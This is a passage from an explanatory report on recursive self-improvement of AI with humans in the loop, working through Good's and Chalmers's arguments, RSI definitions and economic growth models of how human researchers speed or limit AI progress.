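# Recursive self-improvement with humans in the loop: whether people speed up the growth of AI capability, and where the models stop

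## What recursive self-improvement with human help means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps make better AI, which then helps more. Writers have discussed it since the 1960s, mostly as something machines would one day do without people. In today's AI laboratories, people still propose ideas, choose what to try, judge the results and decide what to release. Whether their work speeds up or slows the growth of AI capability is a quantitative question, and answering it requires a few distinctions that writers on the subject often blur.

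### Good's argument and its missing step

Discussions of recursive self-improvement usually start with an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected people to build the first "ultraintelligent" machine and machines to design all the later ones. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted this argument at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control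 it. Later writers often drop this proviso, though Vernor Vinge kept it in *Technological Singularity* (1993).

If each machine can design a better one, capability rises, but how much and how soon remain open, so the explosion does not follow from the premises as they stand. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor manages a 5 percent improvement, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine designs a better one, yet capability never rises more than about 21 percent above where it started. If instead the gains stay equal but each takes twice as long to find as the one before, capability rises forever at a slower and slower rate.

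*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the field's vocabulary, quotes the premise that the philosopher David Chalmers used to fill this gap in 2010. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Nobody can establish that by definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why an explosion might not happen even after AI has taken over all AI research. Ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and progress may have to wait for some scarce input.

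Good had made a more modest claim earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage, and explained in a note that he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is a claim about pace, so it would hold even if science jumped to a much higher speed and then stayed at it. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

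### Three current uses of the term

AI companies now often talk about RSI but disagree on what it means. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the current uses of the term.

In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means any feedback in which models' abilities help to make better models. The METR researchers count Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk among those who use the term this way. By this definition, RSI is years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next.

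Others, such as the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, keep the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, uses the term most strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Usage is loose, even for Clark. In the same month, he distinguished this "maximalist" RSI from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound, and Cunningham records both senses.

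RSI also has an older meaning. Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that when Yudkowsky discussed RSI in 2008, he meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this "hard" RSI and the replacement of human AI researchers by AI ones "easy" RSI. Lermen's objection to the newer usage is fair as history, but by 2026 most of the argument is about whole laboratories.

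From here on, this report uses RSI in the loosest of these senses, which includes full automation as a special case. The drawback is breadth, since almost any technology has contributed to its own improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. But defining RSI as full automation would rule out asking what people add, and defining it as accelerating growth would rule out asking whether the process accelerates. As far as outsiders can tell, full automation also hasn't happened yet. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

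### What people do in a round of improvement

In one round of recursive self-improvement, a model helps to make the next, better model. Suppose a company wants its next model to be better at repairing faulty software. A researcher notices that the present model loses track of what it is doing in long repairs, and contributes the idea of training on longer ones. Her manager sets the direction by giving her idea this month's computing time and turning down a rival project on image recognition. Experienced programmers supply data by writing example repairs for the AI to learn from. The present model does much of the remaining work. It writes the training code, invents practice faults and runs the smaller experiments. Once the new model has been tested, someone has to evaluate whether it repairs software better or has only learned to satisfy the tests. Finally, a person with the authority to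 say no decides whether to approve the new model. If approved, it helps to make its own successor.

One person can hold several of these roles, and AI can take over part of any of them. They affect growth in different ways, though:

- A good idea or a good choice of direction raises the gain from a round.
- Data can do the same, and can bring in facts that the model had no way of finding for itself. An editor's addition to Good's 1962 essay already raised this possibility: in the hardest fields, human scientists might keep an advantage through experiences "not translatable into machine language".
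- Evaluation keeps the next round from building on a false gain.
- Approval adds nothing to capability directly. Its purpose is to stop a model that the company should not release or train further.

Human help also takes time. If a reviewer's advice doubles the gain from a round but reading the work doubles the length of the round, yearly progress stays roughly the same. So listing the valuable things people contribute is not enough to establish that they speed up the process.

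### Two different comparisons

Most reports about AI in the laboratories concern whether AI speeds up human researchers, which can be tested by comparing people working with AI to people working without it. Testing whether human researchers speed up AI requires comparing people working with AI to AI working alone. People call both effects a "speed-up", so they can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

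*Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence, uses farming to show that machines can bring very large benefits and still depend completely on people. If farmers had to give up all their machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. If all the people left instead, yields would fall by 100 percent, because the machines would stand idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent because people and machines depend on each other.

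Cotra names three milestones on the way out of that dependence. A field reaches "adequacy" when machines can make any progress on their own, however slow. It reaches "parity" when losing the machines would slow progress more than losing all the people. It reaches "supremacy" when progress would be faster without people. Chess has already reached supremacy. A human paired with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by accepting every move his own program proposes.

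By this measure, then, people speed up the process until supremacy, even in a field where AI does most of the work. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point where dismissing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 percent. At that threshold, progress would still be a third faster with the staff than with AI alone.

The two comparisons can give very different results. In a hypothetical laboratory, people alone would make 1 unit of progress a month, AI alone would make 20, and the two together would make 18, because the AI has to wait while people check its work. Together they would progress 18 times as fast as people alone but 10% slower than AI alone.

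In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had not yet reached adequacy and that progress would stop within weeks without people, though she was far from certain and newer models may have made her judgement out of date. If she was right, people were indispensable at that time, and no experiment could have given a finite figure for how much they sped AI up, because the figure is progress with people divided by progress by AI alone, which would have been zero.

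The presence of people does not prove that the AI needs them, either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automation from "automatability", the point at which AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. Companies might keep their researchers past that point because new methods spread slowly or regulation requires it.

### Pace and growth rate

Suppose the capability of the best AI, on some scale, doubles every year, and a new research tool lets laboratories double it every six months. Growth is faster but still exponential. The growth rate keeps rising only if each new model shortens the doubling time again. A brilliant human researcher or a fixed piece of software can speed up growth without making the growth rate keep rising.

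The table shows four ways in which a quantity that starts at 1 might grow over five years.

| Year | Slower than exponential (add 1 each year) | Exponential (double each year) | Faster than exponential (multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, ...) | Singular (5 divided by the years left until year 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
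| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | no finite value |

If a quantity starts at 1 and gains 1 each year, its growth rate falls from 100 percent in the first year to 20 percent in the fifth. If it doubles each year, its growth rate stays constant. If it is multiplied by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on, its growth rate rises without limit, but the quantity is still finite at every date. In singular growth, the growth rate is proportional to the level already reached, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 2.5 years, the second takes 1.25 and the third about 0.6, and infinitely many doublings fit into five years. In a 2019 paper that Cunningham includes in his survey, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call the accelerating but finite version a "Type I" growth explosion and the singular one "Type II".

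No real quantity reaches infinity, so an equation with a singularity can at best describe the years before it, until something the equation leaves out takes over. The singular column is also the lowest in the table for the first three years and only catches up with the slowest of the others in year 4. A few early figures are therefore a poor guide to which kind of growth is under way.

AI capability can grow faster simply because a company hires more researchers and buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call acceleration self-sustaining only if it happens while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In their model, this occurs when a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the rate of further gains by more than 1 percent. If AI improves only some parts of the training process, the acceleration may last only until the other parts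 limit growth, which they call a growth spurt. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches a singularity, a far stronger claim than the one Good made in 1962.

### What the numbers measure

Calculating how fast AI capability grows requires a way to measure it, but nobody can measure intelligence directly, in people or in machines. Researchers use proxies, mainly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number, which is higher for models that do better on harder tests. Its scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between models are meaningful.

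Another common proxy is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. If models gain a steady number of points a year, their progress is therefore a straight line on the index and an exponential curve on the time horizon. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* concludes that neither curve gives the true shape of progress. No known scale of AI capability has units that represent the same amount anywhere on the scale, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, and the intervals on the ECI come from the statistical assumptions behind it. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the index in their own estimates, also call both measures flawed.

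The essay's case against reading magnitudes off these scales is persuasive, so growth can be called "exponential" or "faster than exponential" only on a named scale. The order of events depends less on the choice of scale. If people and AI together would reach a certain score a year before AI alone, they would still be a year ahead after any rescaling that kept better models above worse ones.

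## Putting human work into the equation for self-improvement

To calculate how much time people save, we need an equation with a term for their work. The best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion either have no such term or include people at first and then drop them.

### From Chalmers's thesis to Bostrom's formula

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) presents his argument as a chain of systems. AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than any human, and AI₀ is whoever built it. Each machine builds the next, which surpasses it by at least as much as AI₁ surpassed AI₀. Under his proportionality thesis, the chain continues because each machine is a better designer than the last. In the formal version, AI₀ is "us", so people build AI₁ but have no part in building the later systems.

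The thesis also leaves out time. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations, whether a generation lasts a week or a decade. Chalmers adds the premise that later machines will run on much faster hardware than brains to conclude that superintelligence would come soon. In his most extreme case, each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Growth is then singular, reaching infinity in four calendar years.

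*Why AI may not foom*, a forum essay whose title uses a slang word for sudden takeoff, turns the thesis into an equation with time in it:

du/dt = s × u

Here u is the quality of the AI's software, du/dt is the rate at which u rises, and s is a constant that determines how fast the software improves. Money in a bank account follows the same equation, with s as the interest rate. The essay estimates s from the record of human researchers. If, after 80 years of research, someone builds an AI exactly as good as all the world's AI researchers together, it should progress at their pace, adding one year's worth of research each year to the 80 already done. That makes s 1.25 percent a year, so the software takes more than fifty years to double in quality.

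The fifty-year figure comes from measuring software in years of past research, which makes past progress a straight line by definition. Other measures give very different results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms made it 700 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026 to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model. That is about 2.5-fold a year, and an AI equal to the researchers would start from that pace. But the essay is right that matching the human researchers gives the AI only their pace. If they keep working alongside it and their contributions add up, the pace of progress doubles.

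The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the human contribution a place of its own. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014) he proposed this formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort each further unit of intelligence requires. Some of the effort comes from the system itself, some from the project building it, and some from the rest of the world, which supplies resources such as chips and published research. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work.

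Ordinary companies are a long way from crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, uses Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

Bostrom's formula is true by definition. Recalcitrance is whatever number makes the two sides equal, so no observation could refute the formula. Any prediction requires further assumptions about who supplies the effort and how recalcitrance changes.

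### A constant amount of human work

The simplest assumption is that recalcitrance stays constant. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, works through this case and treats the system's optimisation power as proportional to its intelligence, I. He then leaves out the human team, on the grounds that if I keeps growing, the system's own work will eventually dwarf theirs. That is reasonable for the distant future, but it removes the very thing whose effect is in question. With the team left in, the equation is:

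dI/dt = h + aI

People add h units of intelligence a year, and the AI adds a units a year for each unit it already has. If I starts at 1, the solution is:

I(t) = (1 + h/a)e^(at) − h/a

If a = 0.5 and h = 1, people at first contribute twice as much as the AI. Crossover, when aI equals h, comes at I = 2, after about seven months. Intelligence reaches 100 after 7.1 years, compared with 9.2 years without people.

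People therefore save at most about 2.2 years, however high the target. They save 0.8 years on the way to I = 2, 1.8 years on the way to 10 and almost 2.2 years on the way to 100. The limit is (1/a) ln(1 + h/a), where ln is the natural logarithm. The saving levels off because human work eventually leaves the system three times as intelligent as AI alone would have made it by the same date, and AI alone needs about 2.2 years to triple its intelligence.

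Hiring more people helps less and less. Doubling h to 2 raises the eventual lead from threefold to fivefold, but the most time people can save rises only from 2.2 to 3.2 years.

In this model, people's work saves more time after the AI overtakes them at crossover than before, simply because they work for much longer after it. If everyone left at crossover, intelligence would reach 100 after 8.4 years. People's work before crossover therefore saves about 0.8 years, and their work afterwards saves another 1.35.

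A constant amount of human work means AI reaches each level of capability sooner, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate. With people, the growth rate (dI/dt divided by I) starts at 1.5 a year and falls towards 0.5, which is the rate for AI alone throughout.

### When improvement gets easier or harder

Hoffman also works out what happens if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent finds each further unit half as costly. AI alone then follows dI/dt = aI², which is singular growth. With people the equation becomes:

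dI/dt = I(h + aI)

In this model, human work alone would make AI capability grow at a steady exponential rate, so it would never reach infinity. With AI work alone, capability reaches infinity after 1/a years, which is 2 years with the same numbers as before. With both, it reaches infinity after (1/h) ln(1 + h/a) years, or about 1.1 years.

If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, AI alone adds the same amount of intelligence every year. The table compares the three cases, again with a = 0.5, h = 1 and I = 1 at the start.

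| Recalcitrance as I rises | dI/dt with people | Years to I = 100, AI alone | Years to I = 100, people and AI | Share of the wait saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | (h + aI)/I | 198 | 184 | 7 percent |
| Stays constant | h + aI | 9.2 | 7.1 | 23 percent |
| Falls in inverse proportion | I(h + aI) | 1.98 | 1.08 | 46 percent |

People save the largest share of the wait where the feedback is strongest, even though the AI outgrows them soonest there. Most of the wait in that case comes while the AI is still weak, when human work counts for most. With falling recalcitrance, AI alone takes a full year to get from an intelligence of 1 to 2, and less than another year to get from 2 to 100. With rising recalcitrance, nearly all of the wait comes at high levels of intelligence, where the AI is already doing almost all the work.

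Bostrom's formula doesn't determine which row of the table applies. Bostrom offered Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a possible example of falling recalcitrance. Hoffman doubts it, because the industry also put more and more resources into achieving each doubling. He cites a 2013 study of many industries with exponentially falling costs, which found that production doubled in less time than costs took to halve. If rising effort explains the steady progress, Moore's law is poor evidence that improvement gets easier, and may be evidence that it gets harder.

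### When only people do the research

Economists have a standard model for progress that depends on ever more effort. Charles Jones published it in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues use it as the starting point for their own models of AI:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can train a model to the same capability with half the computing power. L is the amount of human research labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β is above 0 if improvements get harder to find.

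Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is L^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. If the workforce grows at rate n and efficiency at rate g, the top grows at λn and the bottom at βg. Setting them equal gives:

g = λn/β

If λ and β are both 0.5 and the workforce doubles every year, efficiency also doubles every year. If hiring then stops, efficiency keeps rising, but its growth rate has halved by the time efficiency has quadrupled.

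Human work matters far more in Jones's model than in the equation h + aI, because Jones's model gives the AI no part in the research. The growth of the human workforce determines the long-run growth rate, which falls towards zero if the workforce stops growing. In the earlier equation, the AI determined the long-run growth rate, and a constant staff saved about two years. If h grew at rate n instead of staying constant, the long-run growth rate would be the larger of n and a.

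History fits Jones's assumption about ideas fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others on industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also found too little feedback to sustain acceleration when they leave out AI's contribution to the research.

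### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues then add AI to the research, where it works alongside human labour to find the next improvements. AI capability, C, depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Whether growth then accelerates depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same.

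Suppose efficiency, A, rises by 1 percent. This affects dA/dt, the pace of further improvement, in two ways:

- Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, whoever is looking. This is the self-feedback, and in Jones's model its elasticity is 1 − β.
- Higher efficiency makes the AI more capable, and a more capable AI finds improvements faster. The strength of this loop is the elasticity of capability to efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of the pace of improvement to capability.

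The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A. Since A has itself gone up by 1 percent, the growth rate rises only if dA/dt has gone up by more than 1 percent. Acceleration therefore requires:

self-feedback + (efficiency to capability) × (capability to pace of improvement) > 1

For example, suppose the self-feedback is 0.3 and 1 percent more efficiency brings 1.5 percent more capability. If 1 percent more capability speeds up improvement by 0.4 percent, the total is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.9, and growth gradually slows. If it speeds up improvement by 0.5 percent instead, the total is 1.05 and growth accelerates. A small change in how useful AI is to researchers can change whether growth slows or accelerates.

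The condition holds the amount of human labour fixed, so a company with a thousand researchers can meet it while still employing all of them, as long as growth would speed up without further hiring. The elasticities can also depend on the number of researchers, so the same AI might meet the condition in one company but not in another.

A related test does remove people. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, models what happens once AI has replaced every human researcher and no step waits for a person. Research labour then rises in proportion to software quality. The key quantity is r = λα/β, where α is the weight in research of thinking, as opposed to computing power for experiments. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before, so progress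 accelerates if r is above 1.

Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. Even if 1.2 is right, the acceleration could be mild. With λα = 0.3 and β = 0.25, for example, which give r = 1.2, each doubling takes only 3 percent less time than the last. Forethought also assumes that r falls steadily as software approaches its physical limits, so the acceleration eventually ends.

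Human labour can be part of a feedback loop. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the example of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people grew more food and found better ways of growing it. An AI company has a similar loop if it uses revenue from better models to hire more researchers. Holding labour fixed leaves out this loop, so a company could accelerate for years through hiring and still fail the condition.

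### Why adding people lowers the measured feedback

In the equation dI/dt = h + aI, the elasticity of progress to the AI's intelligence is:

aI/(h + aI)

This elasticity, which measures the strength of the feedback, is the AI's share of current progress. Without people it is always 1, exactly on the threshold, and growth is exponential. With h = 1 and a = 0.5, adding people triples the initial pace of improvement, from 0.5 to 1.5 units a year, but the elasticity starts at one third instead of 1. With twice as many people, the initial pace is 2.5 units a year and the elasticity starts at 0.2. The elasticity is below 1 in both cases, so the growth rate falls over time, but at every date the system is more intelligent than it would be without people.

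With falling recalcitrance, people lower the elasticity at the start from 2 to about 1.33. That is still above 1, so growth accelerates either way. But in between these cases, people can change the result of the test. Suppose the AI's contribution grows a little faster than its intelligence:

dI/dt = h + aI^1.2

AI alone has an elasticity of 1.2 and accelerates from the beginning. With people and the same numbers as before, the elasticity starts at 0.4. The growth rate falls from 1.5 a year to a low of about 0.88, when I is about 6.8, and then rises. Someone who measured the feedback early would find no self-sustaining acceleration, even though it comes later and the people are not holding the AI back.

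Outside help speeds a project up, though a comparison in *Superintelligence 6* can suggest that it slows one down. Two projects start at the same size and rate of growth, but one makes all of its own improvements and the other gets most of them from the rest of the world. The project without help reaches its singularity much sooner. The same thing happens in the equation h + aI. Suppose two systems start at I = 1 and are improving by 1.5 units a year. If all of the improvement comes from the AI, then a = 1.5 and the system reaches 100 in 3.1 years. If two thirds comes from people, then a = 0.5 and it takes 7.1 years. The system with help is slower because its AI is weaker, and without the people it would take 9.2 years. It is therefore hard to predict a laboratory's future progress from its current pace without also knowing how much of the work people are doing.

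### What one number and fixed coefficients leave out

All of these equations treat the growing quantity as a single number. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers's and Bostrom's conclusions rest on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Thorstad also requires anyone who predicts a singularity to name the quantity that will accelerate and to claim that its acceleration will break the continuity of human history. The equations don't meet either requirement. With the same AI and the same people at the start, the time until I = 100 is about 1 year or 184 years, depending on the assumptions about recalcitrance, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom measured which assumptions are right. This supports Thorstad's objection to confident predictions of an explosion, but it isn't evidence for slow growth.

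Chalmers conceded that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive depends less on the choice of scale. They measure algorithmic efficiency in computing power, which has natural units. Their scale for capability is arbitrary, but it cancels out because stretching it raises one elasticity in the loop and lowers the other by the same factor.

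But the ability to improve AI may not rise in step with other abilities. Chalmers therefore offers a version of his argument that does not require general intelligence. It needs one capacity that amplifies itself, perhaps programming, and other capacities that rise with it. He leaves open how closely they would be linked. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a weak link by separating the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones lag behind. People who are better than the AI at broad work might then make the feedback loop's results much more useful while contributing little to the loop itself.

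The coefficients are unlikely to stay constant either. In a growth spurt, for example, AI improves only some of the steps in training. If two steps use equal amounts of computing power and one stops needing any, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. The coefficient a then falls towards zero, unless people or a different AI improve the other step. The human term changes too. AI tools make researchers more productive, so h may rise with I, and the leading companies have been hiring quickly.

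The most serious omission in these equations is that people can slow the AI down. The term h is positive, and the AI works as well with people as it does alone. Suppose instead that waiting for human checks halves the AI's own contribution, from a = 0.5 to a = 0.25, while people still add h = 1. People and AI together are then ahead of AI alone for the first 5.5 years, until I reaches 16. AI alone then takes the lead and reaches 100 in 9.2 years, compared with 12.1 for the two together. If the checks reduce the AI's contribution by only a tenth, the two together stay ahead for about 23 years, by which time I has passed 100,000. On these assumptions, even a small drag on the AI eventually outweighs any constant amount of human work, though this can take a very long time.

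The equation h + aI also assumes that the AI can make progress without people. If Cotra was right in April 2026 that AI research would stop within weeks without them, then a was zero for AI alone, however large it was when people were involved. An equation that adds the two contributions separately cannot represent this dependence.

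## Whether AI research effort can replace human effort or needs it

Economists use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function when one input might replace another or might be useless without it. For research by people and AI, the function is:

R = [αH^ρ + (1 − α)M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the amount of effective research, H is human effort and M is machine effort, meaning research done by AI. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of human effort. The exponent ρ is at most 1 and determines how easily one kind of effort replaces the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. The function covers only amounts of work, so it leaves out time the AI spends waiting for people.

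If α = 0.5 and ρ = 1, then R = (H + M)/2. Human and AI effort are perfect substitutes here, and they add up as in the expression h + aI. If H and M both start at 1, raising M to 1,000 raises R from 1 to 500.5, and people then account for about 0.1% of research.

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the function becomes:

R = 2HM/(H + M)

Research again starts at 1 when H = M = 1. Raising M to 10 brings it to 1.82, and raising M to 1,000 brings it to 1.998. When M is very large, R is almost 2H because H + M is almost the same as M. Unlimited machine effort therefore only doubles research, and doubling the number of people at that point would double it again.

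The table shows how much research gets done for several values of ρ, with α = 0.5 and H = 1 except in the last column.

| ρ | σ | M = 10 | M = 1,000 | M = 1,000, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 5.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| −2.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |

In the last two rows, people are a "bottleneck", but research would stop without them. Progress would be faster with more people, or with an AI that could do their part of the work. In the first two rows, people still help, but only a little once machine effort is plentiful.

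The value of ρ can also decide whether AI progress accelerates. In Jones's equation from the previous section, with R as the research effort, algorithmic efficiency A follows dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β). Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if AI does all the research at fixed computing power, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so A would reach infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the exponent is 1.25. If research also needs a fixed number of people and ρ = −1, R can never exceed 2H. As A grows, the exponent then falls towards 0.75, and growth becomes slower than exponential.

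### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. He attributes this to "weak links", the slow tasks that limit overall productivity. For example, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

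Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made an earlier version of the argument in a paper first circulated in 2017. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, they found that AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and cause a growth singularity, but that the sectors hardest to improve would keep growth bounded.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much a weak link matters. In their model of the US economy, either a person or a machine can perform a given task, but all the tasks are essential and σ between them is below 1. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of total costs. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

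(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, this is 2, the same ceiling as before. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent if σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of the economy. Infinitely productive machines for all of it would raise output by less than 20 percent if σ = 0.3, the value they use in their main results.

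The same formula can describe research at an AI company. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that make up 90 percent of the cost of research. People remain essential in all three of the following cases, but research output rises 2.7-fold if σ = 0.3, tenfold if σ = 0.5 and a thousandfold if σ = 0.75.

Evidence from the wider economy doesn't narrow this down much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ between capital and labour in the United States. In the CES function with equal weights, this range gives a ceiling from about 1.8 to more than 100 times the starting level. The paper argues that only values of ρ below about −2 would prevent massive increases in output, and that such values are probably implausible. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 corresponds to a ρ of −2.3. The two σ figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is for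 capital and labour and the other is for tasks, and neither comes from AI research.

### When fewer tasks need people

The ceiling of 2 assumes that people keep doing the same share of the work, but AI companies are trying to reduce that share. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also note in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that researchers can spend more time on the remaining tasks once AI does the others.

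Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks with σ = 0.5 between them, and people start out doing all of them. Machines then become infinitely good at half the tasks. If the people who used to do those tasks go home, research doubles. If they help with the other half instead, each remaining task gets twice as much human effort, and research doubles again. In general, when people are still needed for a fraction u of the tasks, the most research they can support is:

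R = H × (1/u)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5, this is H/u². Research can reach 100 times its original level when people do a tenth of the tasks, and 10,000 times when they do a hundredth.

Suppose the fraction of tasks that need people falls by 20 percent every year. With σ = 0.5, the limit on research rises by 56 percent a year. After ten years, people do 11 percent of the tasks, and the limit is 87 times as high as at the start. Research still needs people throughout, but the limit isn't fixed.

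For small changes, automation adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth rate, where x is the rate at which the human share shrinks. Jones and Tonetti use an x of 1.7 percent a year for US private business and 4 percent for the computer industry. With σ = 0.3, automation adds about 2.4 and 5.7 percentage points to annual growth, respectively. These figures are rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". They also describe their results as preliminary.

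If better AI also speeds up automation, growth can accelerate while people are still needed. With σ = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to 1/(u × A^0.25). This rate rises if each doubling of efficiency automates more than about 16 percent of the tasks that people still do, assuming there is always enough machine effort for the other tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

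The tasks that AI never learns to do matter most in the long run. If 5 percent of tasks always need people and σ = 0.5, research can rise at most 400-fold without more or better researchers. If AI eventually does everything, that limit disappears. It may be hard to tell early on which will happen. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on US private business, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do all the tasks or 3 percent always need people. When they assume that machines improve as fast as in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. These dates are for the whole economy and don't predict when AI research might be fully automated.

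A single, constant elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and AI is probably wrong. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines can replace each other within a task but depend on each other across tasks, and the boundary between human and machine tasks moves. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, uses a constant substitution parameter (ρ) for human and AI labour, but its documentation says the real relationship is probably more complex and changes over time.

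### If AI can do everything

Like the Forethought model in the previous section, Eth and Davidson's model starts once AI can replace every human researcher. Its stock of chips stays fixed.

In the simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, the third takes just over one, and the equation gives infinite efficiency after eight months.

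They summarise this with r, the number of times software doubles whenever total research effort to date doubles. As before, progress accelerates if r is above 1. They draw on estimates of r from several fields where people did the research:

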